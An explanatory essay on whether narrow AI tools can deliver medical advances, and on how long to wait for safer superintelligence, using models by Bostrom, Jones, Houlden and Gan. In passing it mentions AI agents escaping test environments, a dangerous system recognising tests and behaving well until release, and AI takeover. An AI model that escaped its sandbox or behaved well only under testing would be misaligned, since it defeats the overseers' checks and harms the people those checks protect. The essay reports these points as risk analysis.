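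Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technology that protects people without giving a government or company much more power over them. His medical examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine development. An air filter in a school works against many airborne viruses, including ones doctors haven't identified, and is no use to someone planning an attack.

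Few technologies are so clearly protective. Nielsen notes that brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with a rogue superintelligence but could also create new opportunities for misuse. AI tools for designing vaccines raise the same problem, because they depend on knowledge of how viruses work.

### Where narrow tools may fall short

AlphaFold succeeded partly because scientists had already collected the right data. The organisation that runs the US part of the Protein Data Bank estimates that each structure cost about $100,000 to determine, so the 170,000 structures in the training data cost about $17 billion. No similar archive records how patients with different tumours respond to each drug, and Turbine found fewer than 4,000 usable cases. Tool AI could therefore need a lot of public money for data before it repeats AlphaFold's success. A superintelligence would face the same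 shortage, as Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology, but it might get more out of the existing data.

Narrow systems are also poor at deciding what to study next, and general models can help with this. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over about 36,000 reactions, GPT-5 found recipes that cut the cost of making one test protein by 40%. The laboratory could measure each result quickly, and cancer researchers rarely get feedback that fast.

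Anthropic made a larger claim in September, saying that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). The credit is disputed. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude may still have been useful, but its success is weak evidence that AI can do such research without human scientists.

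Narrow AI also had a good result in 2026, in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. The AI group had 12% fewer cancers that appeared between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is a difference of only 11 cases, which could easily be chance. The AI much more clearly reduced radiologists' work, cutting the number of readings they had to do by 44%.

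Neither GPT-5 nor Claude is a superintelligence, so their results are compatible with the statement that Tegmark and Bengio signed. The results are harder to reconcile with the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page he wrote with Soares, Yudkowsky supports narrow AI for medicine but wants everyone to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer. A better general research assistant would probably bring it closer.

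How much people would lose by relying on tools depends heavily on whether superintelligence could shorten clinical trials and review. In the earlier example, a drug needs 5 years of discovery and 7 years of trials and review. If tools made discovery three times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.7. If superintelligence made discovery ten times faster, the total would be 7.5 years, so tools would deliver 74% of the time superintelligence would save. But if superintelligence also cut trials and review to one year, the total would be 1.5 years, and tools would deliver only 32% of the saving.

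A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks AGI might find ways to prove that drugs work without human trials, and could bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. Nobody knows how to do this yet. An AI would need very good patient data to predict the effects of drugs well enough to replace trials, and regulators would have to compare its predictions with real trials for years before trusting it.

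Companies will also want AI tools that can act without waiting for approval. If an AI needs 200 steps to complete a project, and a scientist takes five minutes to approve each one, she spends nearly 17 hours on approvals. A rival who lets the AI run by itself saves those hours. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would also become more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. On Mars, where live control from Earth is impossible, machines need some autonomy. But that autonomy can be narrow, since a rover can steer around rocks by itself without being able to write software or do medical research.

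Competitors may build the general system anyway. Tegmark answers that the United States and China would each want safety standards for their own protection, because neither gains from a superintelligence it can't control. This should persuade a government that believes loss of control is likely, but one that puts the chance at 1% might accept the risk for a large military advantage. Tegmark therefore has to persuade governments of the danger of superintelligence as well as the benefits of tools, and they would still need a way to enforce their standards.

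### Knowledge that helps both doctors and attackers

Even if everyone kept to tools, people could still misuse them. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can fully separate them. Nielsen adds that an AI that obeys its user perfectly is still dangerous if the user wants to kill people.

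Drug discovery has already shown how a narrow AI tool could be misused. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues asked their company's AI to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, and manufacturing a weapon is much harder than designing one. But the AI was the kind of narrow tool that Javorsky recommends for predicting whether drugs are safe.

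Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what a model learns. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of life, left viruses that infect people, other animals and plants out of its training data. This gives up some medical benefit, because vaccine researchers study the same viruses. Leaving out data is also less reliable once anyone can download the model, since users may be able to train the missing knowledge back in. Keep The Future Human therefore calls for strong limits on the public release of powerful tools. Buterin worries more about giving a few companies or governments control over them. Keeping a dangerous model private reduces the risk from terrorists but increases the power of whoever holds it.

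The largest developers now treat biological misuse as a serious risk. They rate how much a model could help an attacker in its system card, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. These are the developers' own judgments, and they rest mainly on written tests and expert opinion because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a weapon.

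The best experiment on novices gave a more reassuring result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard tasks over several weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

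So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even hurt performance. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The trial is also little guide to the well-resourced groups that worry Anthropic, because they would already have people with laboratory skills. For novices, the results suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was still a large obstacle, which would also slow down an inexperienced researcher looking for a cure.

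### Piper and Demsas on an AI that could cure cancer

In 2026 Kelsey Piper and Jerusalem Demsas, two journalists at The Argument, held a public debate in San Francisco on whether AI can cure cancer. Piper expects AI to transform the world but doubts it will transform cancer research. She thinks language models do best when they can check their answers, as in mathematics or programming, and much of cancer biology offers no quick check. According to Slow Boring, she expects progress against cancer to continue at roughly the rate of the past 40 years. She thinks AI can still be worthwhile through many small improvements, just as most companies do some good without curing a disease.

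*Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) argues that AI is good at finding patterns, which could help doctors catch tumours early. Almost all patients with breast cancer that hasn't spread survive at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. Early detection does save lives, but that comparison exaggerates how many. If doctors find a tumour three years sooner and the patient still dies on the same date, she has survived three years longer after diagnosis without living any longer. Screening also finds some slow-growing tumours that would never have killed anyone.

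Existing treatments also have to reach patients. Two-thirds of hepatitis C patients don't get proper treatment, according to the show notes for the debate. Even if the remaining third all took the modern drugs, which cure 95% of cases, only about 32% of all patients would be cured. Better insurance and more clinics could help untreated patients now, without new AI.

Demsas also asks whether people would want to live alongside an AI powerful enough to cure cancer. She points out that AI leaders mean different things when they talk about AI curing cancer. Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold, which scientists already use. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a man who used ChatGPT to help find the people and techniques to make a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog. Amodei, as Demsas reads him, expects AI to build better AI until one system can solve almost everything.

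Her question is hardest to answer for Amodei's version. An AI that could work out how to cure hundreds of cancers, run the laboratories and improve itself could probably do many other things, including some its makers would want to prevent. Piper joked that Claude itself might advise against it if you asked it to build God to cure cancer.

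## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

If narrow tools can't achieve all of the grand goals, people who want the rest have to decide how long to wait for advanced AI to become safer. Each day of waiting means up to 170,000 deaths that advanced AI could have prevented, on Bostrom's figures.

After campaigners called for a moratorium on AI development in 2023, a critic objected that people with terminal illnesses couldn't wait. Kelsey Piper took this objection seriously in her essay *The costs of caution*. Five million families a year bury a child under five, she wrote, and AI could give medicine hundreds of millions of researchers in place of tens of thousands. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted companies to slow down, because nobody could recover from the worst kind of catastrophe.

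In that essay, Piper thought there was a good chance that cancer would be cured within years of AI becoming able to do all of a scientist's research. If the doubts she expressed in her 2026 debate with Demsas are right, waiting harms cancer patients less than the essay implied.

Delaying AI by one year would lose at most 62 million lives, while extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This simple calculation doesn't show when to stop waiting, because the first year of safety research may help much more than the tenth.

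### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a simpler choice, between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do for people who exist now or will exist whichever choice is made. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the same as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

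If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the average remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, the average is 42 years, with a 3% chance of a very long life and a 97% chance of immediate death.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence left ageing largely untreated and people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, it would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be two thirds.

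Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable overall. Extinction would also prevent all possible future lives, and he leaves the impersonal view, which counts their value too, for later work. He also writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Some critics object to the gamble itself on ethical grounds. But even for someone who cares only about living as long as possible, 97% would be a bad risk to take if waiting a few years could reduce it.

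### When the risk is low enough

Bostrom includes that option by assuming that the catastrophe probability falls steadily as safety research advances. In his timing rule, m0 is the hazard rate of death before launch, meaning the chance per year that a living person dies, and m1 is the lower rate after a successful launch. p is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens now, and k is the rate at which that probability falls.

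Suppose everyone waits a little longer. They get to live through the wait, which is worth one year of life per year. The launch also becomes safer. Its risk falls by kp a year, and avoiding disaster is worth 1/m1 years of life, the life expectancy after success. But each person has a chance m0 per year of dying before the launch, and so of missing an expected (1 − p)/m1 years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

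1 + kp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1.

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging shows that people should wait while p is above

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k),

and launch when it falls to that level. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, the level is 19.4%. The table shows how waiting changes life expectancy at different levels of risk, using the same values.

| Risk if launched now | Years gained per year of waiting | Years lost per year of waiting | Net effect |
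|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 17.5 | 53.5 gained |
| 30% | 43 | 24.5 | 18.5 gained |
| 19.4% | 28.2 | 28.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 15 | 31.5 | 16.5 lost |

If the risk starts at 50%, it takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to 19.4%. The formula in Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same answer. He converts the yearly percentage fall in risk into a continuous rate, so a fall of exactly 10% a year becomes k = 0.105. The best time to launch is then after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%.

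The best wait changes a great deal with the speed of safety progress:

| k | Fall in risk over one year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.2 years |
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% | none | 8.7 years | 18.1 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 14.2 years |
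| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting for little added safety. Waiting longest makes sense when progress falls between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

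The value of 1/40 for m0 makes these waits too short. It correctly gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but it also implies that one person in 40 dies each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 62 million. Real death rates are low for most people alive today and rise as they age. The derivation depends only on the death rate at the time of the decision, which is now about 0.8%. At that rate, with k still at 0.1, people should wait until the risk falls to about 7%, which takes about 20 years from 50%. The death rate among people alive today would rise during the wait, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still much longer than 9.5.

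Better medicine would also justify a longer wait for superintelligence, because fewer people would die in each year of delay. If narrow AI tools halved the death rate in the original example, the best wait would rise from 9.5 years to 15.6.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom accounts for this with a discount rate, which most affects the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only about 33 years, while today's 40 years count as 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in that choice from 97% to 44%.

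The timing rule adds the discount rate to the denominator, so people should wait until the risk is lower. With a discount rate of 3%, the best wait in the main example rises from 9.5 years to 11.6.

Discounting has the opposite effect if life after a successful launch would be much better than life today, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If it would be twice as good, the best wait is 9.3 years without discounting and 6.7 years with a 3% discount rate. Even if it would be infinitely good, people should not launch while the risk is above 35%, because waiting would improve their chance of reaching that life.

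Most people are too risk-averse to accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them. Bostrom represents this with a formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. In his middle case, doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would take the gamble only if the chance of winning were better than 60%. He bases this on health economists' estimates of how people value length of life, which are a weak guide to lives of 1,400 years because nobody has lived that long.

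| Assumptions, with an initial risk of 50% and k = 0.1 | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | 16% | 11.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 26% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 21% | 8.5 years |

These changes move the launch date by a few years at most. Changing the death rate or the speed of safety progress can move it by a decade or more, so those are the assumptions to check first.

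### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

Progress on AI safety is unlikely to be steady. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for weeks or months after AGI first becomes possible, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

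The timing rule shows why this favours a short pause at that point. Suppose the risk is 30% when AGI becomes available, and that k is 1 for the first year and 0.05 afterwards. During that year people should launch only if the risk is 2.4% or lower, so they wait. By the end of the year the risk has fallen to 11%. Because progress has now slowed, any risk below 32% is low enough, so they should launch at once, after a pause exactly as long as the burst of progress.

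A year's wait before AGI exists would achieve much less. With k at 0.1, it would lower a 30% risk only to 27%, and just as many people would die during the wait. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best plan is to bring AGI forward. In one example AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date, including any pause, is 1.3 years away.

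This advice assumes that AGI is fairly safe until its developers launch it. An unreleased system could still escape, or someone could steal it. Bengio's account of AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 is a reason to take the risk of escape seriously. Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, which is one of his reasons for keeping the pause short.

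The developers would also have to stop when the time came. A company with a clear lead could use some of it for safety work, but Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months. A race to AGI could use up that lead and remove the chance to pause when a pause would help most. Bostrom also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries, or chips might pile up and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

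A breakthrough against ageing would change the advice on how long to wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, waiting 50 years for AGI would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Most people alive today could expect to live to see AGI launched, and safety researchers would have decades more to work.

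Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. He assigns equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, so the average is 50%. As safety work advances, the developers run a series of tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. Apart from any reduction in risk due to the safety work, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The developers should therefore use the results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance.

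The tests help only if a dangerous system is more likely to fail them than a safe one. A dangerous system that recognised a test and behaved well until its release would pass, and the developers would become more confident for no good reason. Bostrom adds that testing is of little use if companies won't change their plans when the results are bad.

### Growth against extinction

AI might bring benefits besides longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. His figures below come from this working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in revised form in 2024.

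In his first model, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption, the value of what people buy and use, by 10%, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Americans value an extra year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so running the AI for the first year is worth it.

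As people become richer, they value their lives more and extra consumption less. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% annual risk then cancels the 10% growth. If the annual risk were 2%, it would outweigh the growth from the start, and society should never turn the AI on.

How soon society reaches the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. In that case, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that period.

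When γ is 2, wellbeing in the units Jones uses is 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, even with infinite wealth. The model therefore implies that society should run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, so the model doesn't settle whether the acceptable risk is closer to 4% or 33%.

The choice also depends on how much people already have. With γ at 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept at most about 0.8%.

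Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Society chooses once whether to adopt AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and the death rate may also fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
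|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit their value. A person who already has plenty of everything gains little from more of it, but still gains from another year of life. With the model's discount rate of 1%, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% extends people's lives from the equivalent of 50 years to about 67. That gain alone justifies a risk of 25%. Faster growth accounts for the small remainder when γ is 2 or 3.

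With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Because ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, the limit falls to 7.1%. Promises of abundance are therefore a much weaker reason to accept danger than promises of health, at least for people already comfortable.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

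Jones's analysis leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer, though he notes that delay might be the best choice. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because the surviving 90% could have children and continue the species.

Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the first model by letting the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, so refusing AI no longer meant giving up all growth. In one case, this cut the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With this change, some uses of AI that had looked worthwhile were also no longer worth any risk.

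He then considered a six-month pause to make the AI safer first. He assumed that AI would bring growth of 30% a year and that the pause would lower its annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was usually not worth it. It helped only when people kept benefiting from extra wealth and either cared a lot about the future or saw the risk fall to 0.9%.

Houlden also calculated the best length of pause when the risk fell by 10% or 20% a year. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile in only a few cases. In August 2025 he announced an error in his code, which had sometimes chosen a pause length that was better than similar lengths but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. He left the old table in the post, but because of the error it is not good evidence against long pauses.

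### A limit on risk and a deadline for progress

A government might promise both to keep the danger from AI below a fixed level and not to let a rival country take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises. The question matters for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up.

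In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. A powerful model poses a risk for as long as it operates, and each step to a stronger model brings a separate risk. Slowing down increases the first risk, because the company spends longer with each model, but doesn't change the second. A slower pace therefore helps only if the company uses the extra time well for safety research.

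The main scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The government limits the combined risk of catastrophe from all companies to just under 5% a month, and allows each stage of development to be delayed by at most 12 months.

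Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17 months, well within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

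Gan proposes that the company spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follow its original development timetable with a one-year delay. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth. The company can use the rest for more safety research.

This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Even at that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the assumed productivity, it is 2%.

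Under the plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they would get no services at all for the first 30 months. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to buy the extra computing power the plan depends on, yet in the model, computing power keeps growing anyway.

If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, another plan would give the same 8% chance of catastrophe with a smaller loss of services. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety research before resuming development, and would serve some customers while it developed stronger models. Customers would lose about 4% of five-year services.

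The monthly limit on its own offers little protection. If the danger stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's first plan is much safer because it keeps the danger far below the limit until near the end.

These percentages rest on judgment, not measurement. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the one-year lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says the results show what the group's judgments imply. Other forecasters give a much lower chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that a lower chance doesn't change how productive safety research must be, as long as the monthly limit falls in the same proportion.

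The estimate of safety progress is even less direct. The AI Futures Project judged that strict safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause and calculates that, to produce that drop, each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, safety research would look much less productive, and the government might not be able to keep both promises.

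Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best right at the start, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The start is still the best time even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. If half of what researchers learn from early models also stops being useful for later ones, it is best to start the pause after about nine months, but waiting until then improves the result by only about three percentage points.

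The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gan's scenario begins with AI that can already do all software engineering, which Bostrom might count as close to AGI. Still, his advice to hurry depends on whether safety methods that work on today's models will also protect later ones. If they will, it makes sense to do the safety research early, but if researchers will have to start again with each new generation, they should save more of their time for the final systems.

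### The number nobody has measured

Bostrom's, Houlden's and Gan's results all depend on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Nobody has measured this, as Gan points out. Researchers can test whether each new model lies or breaks rules less often than the last. But a model that breaks half as many rules isn't necessarily half as likely to cause a catastrophe, especially if it is also more capable or better at hiding what it does.

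The timing rule can show what a wrong guess would cost. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and that k is either 0.1 or 0.01. In the first case people should wait 9.5 years, and in the second they should launch at once. With Bostrom's original death rates, the average number of years people can expect to live is as follows:

| Decision | If safety progress is fast (k = 0.1) | If safety progress is slow (k = 0.01) |
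|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 years | 700 years |
| Wait 9.5 years | 899 years | 611 years |

Launching now would mean 199 fewer years of life expectancy than waiting if progress turned out to be fast, but 89 more if it turned out to be slow. Waiting is therefore better on average if the chance of fast progress is above about 31%.

People also don't have to decide in advance how long to wait. They could spend a year finding out how fast safety research is going and then decide again. If progress turned out to be slow, they would have lost about 10 of the 700 years they could otherwise expect.

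## Whose interests and whose consent should count?

Bostrom's timing models count only people alive today. Counting future generations too can justify a much longer wait. Some people alive today also have far more reason to hurry than others, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

### Two views of who counts

A hypothetical drug gives everyone alive 40 more years of healthy life but leaves nobody able to have another child. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, the drug does enormous good because eight billion people gain 320 billion years of life, though any suffering from childlessness counts against that. The impersonal view also counts the people who would never exist because of the drug. If 100 million babies a year would otherwise be born for the next 10,000 years and live 70 years each, the drug would prevent 70 trillion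 years of life, more than 200 times what it adds.

In practice, the people who "will exist anyway" are mostly those alive now, so the person-affecting view is mostly about them. A ten-year pause in AI would change where people work and whom they meet, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the pause. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that big decisions like this usually determine which future people exist, and so leave none of them better or worse off.

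### Why one percentage point can be worth ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* begins with the energy that stars radiate into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Bostrom counts that many potential lives as lost for every century that settlement is delayed, or more than ten trillion a second.

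His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He assumes one star could power 10⁴² calculations a second and a brain needs about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ potential lives lost per second.

Although this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should put safety before speed. A year's delay loses one year of a future that could last for billions, while extinction loses all of it. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years (1% of a billion).

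The person-affecting view counts only people alive today, so a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If we count a billion years of future people, a cut of one in a billion is enough.

That doesn't mean people should wait millions of years, because safety researchers would run out of useful work long before then. In the earlier example, where the catastrophe probability starts at 50% and falls by about 10% a year, people who care only about their own generation should launch after 9.5 years. On the impersonal view they should wait about 180 years, until the risk is one in 100 million. But waiting is dangerous too. Toby Ord's estimates of the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage add up to about 3.6% a century. If a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, the best wait falls to about 50 years.

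The argument also depends on counting future lives about as much as present ones. With a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future of constant value is worth only 100 years of the present, so avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a one-year delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, because a person's pain matters just as much if it happens in the year 3000.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use Bostrom's phrase to mean the value that extinction would destroy. Strictly, it refers to the smaller loss caused by delay.

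### How the same author came to recommend speed

The 2026 paper's advice to move quickly towards AGI surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. But his 2003 paper already had a short section on the person-affecting view. He wrote that if nobody alive could survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, each of the six billion people then living would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. Preventing extinction would be very important, but would have to compete with work on poverty and disease.

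Bostrom then added that medicine might learn to halt ageing within people's lifetimes, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. People alive today might then live immensely long lives, but only if they survived until the technology arrived. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should stress speed, while balancing it against the danger of extinction. The 2026 paper quantifies this argument, and Bostrom says the impersonal analysis he postponed might never get done.

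In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to that choice. He fears that policymakers will take the paper as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for both what they publish now and what they postpone, especially if a catastrophe could come before they publish the rest.

In the forum discussion of the 2026 paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He compared it to one group in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share the votes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the paper often leaves out that its conclusions depend on this view. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding that this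 holds only on the person-affecting view. Habryka is right about that sentence, although the paper's title and introduction do state the restriction.

Habryka also thinks the person-affecting view gives absurd advice when applied to the past. Suppose an earlier generation could have taken a gamble with a 95% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that everyone would live for 1,400 years. The average is 70 years, so people who expected to live another 40 and cared only about average lifespan should have accepted, and we would probably not exist. Defenders can correctly reply that nobody in the past had a gamble with even a 5% chance of working, but that doesn't explain why taking one would have been right.

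### If AI replaces people and settles the stars

Some supporters of faster AI on online forums think the 2003 argument doesn't apply to AI. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might be nobody left to settle the galaxies. But a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist, and it could build its own civilisation and settle them. In their view, an AI takeover would be a disaster for eight billion people, but the vast future would still happen.

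If that is right, only the lives of people alive today are at stake, and each year of delay again has to cut the risk by about 0.8 points. A ten-year delay that cut it by one point in total would fail that test, while a one-year delay that cut it by ten points would easily pass. Supporters of this argument can therefore accept some delays, but only with good evidence that they would make AI much safer.

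The usual reply is that the answer depends on what the AI would value. Bostrom defines existential risk to include any outcome that permanently and drastically cuts short the potential of intelligent life from Earth. An AI civilisation could do that even if it spread across galaxies. If its machines were not conscious, nobody would enjoy what they built, a possibility Bostrom has called a Disneyland without children. Even conscious AIs might be miserable, or use the energy of the stars for something pointless.

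The AI's civilisation would also have to be almost exactly as good as ours for the 2003 argument to lose its force. If it would be 90% as valuable, a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value, and cutting the probability of a takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. If it would be 99.9% as valuable, the same reduction would justify a delay of 10,000 years. If the AI's civilisation would be better than ours, the impersonal view would favour letting it replace us, which most people would take as a reason to doubt the impersonal view.

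Supporters of speed have a stronger objection, which is that they doubt a delay would permanently change what the AI values. If AI with the same aims takes over in 2060 instead of 2040, people gain 20 years but the long future is no different. Anyone who defends a pause by appealing to the distant future has to explain why the effects of the pause would last. Alignment research is meant to provide that explanation, since an AI that reliably did what people intended might go on doing so for a very long time. But nobody can test a prediction about the next billion years, and we can barely predict the effects of most policies over 30 years.

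### Thorstad's argument from continuing danger

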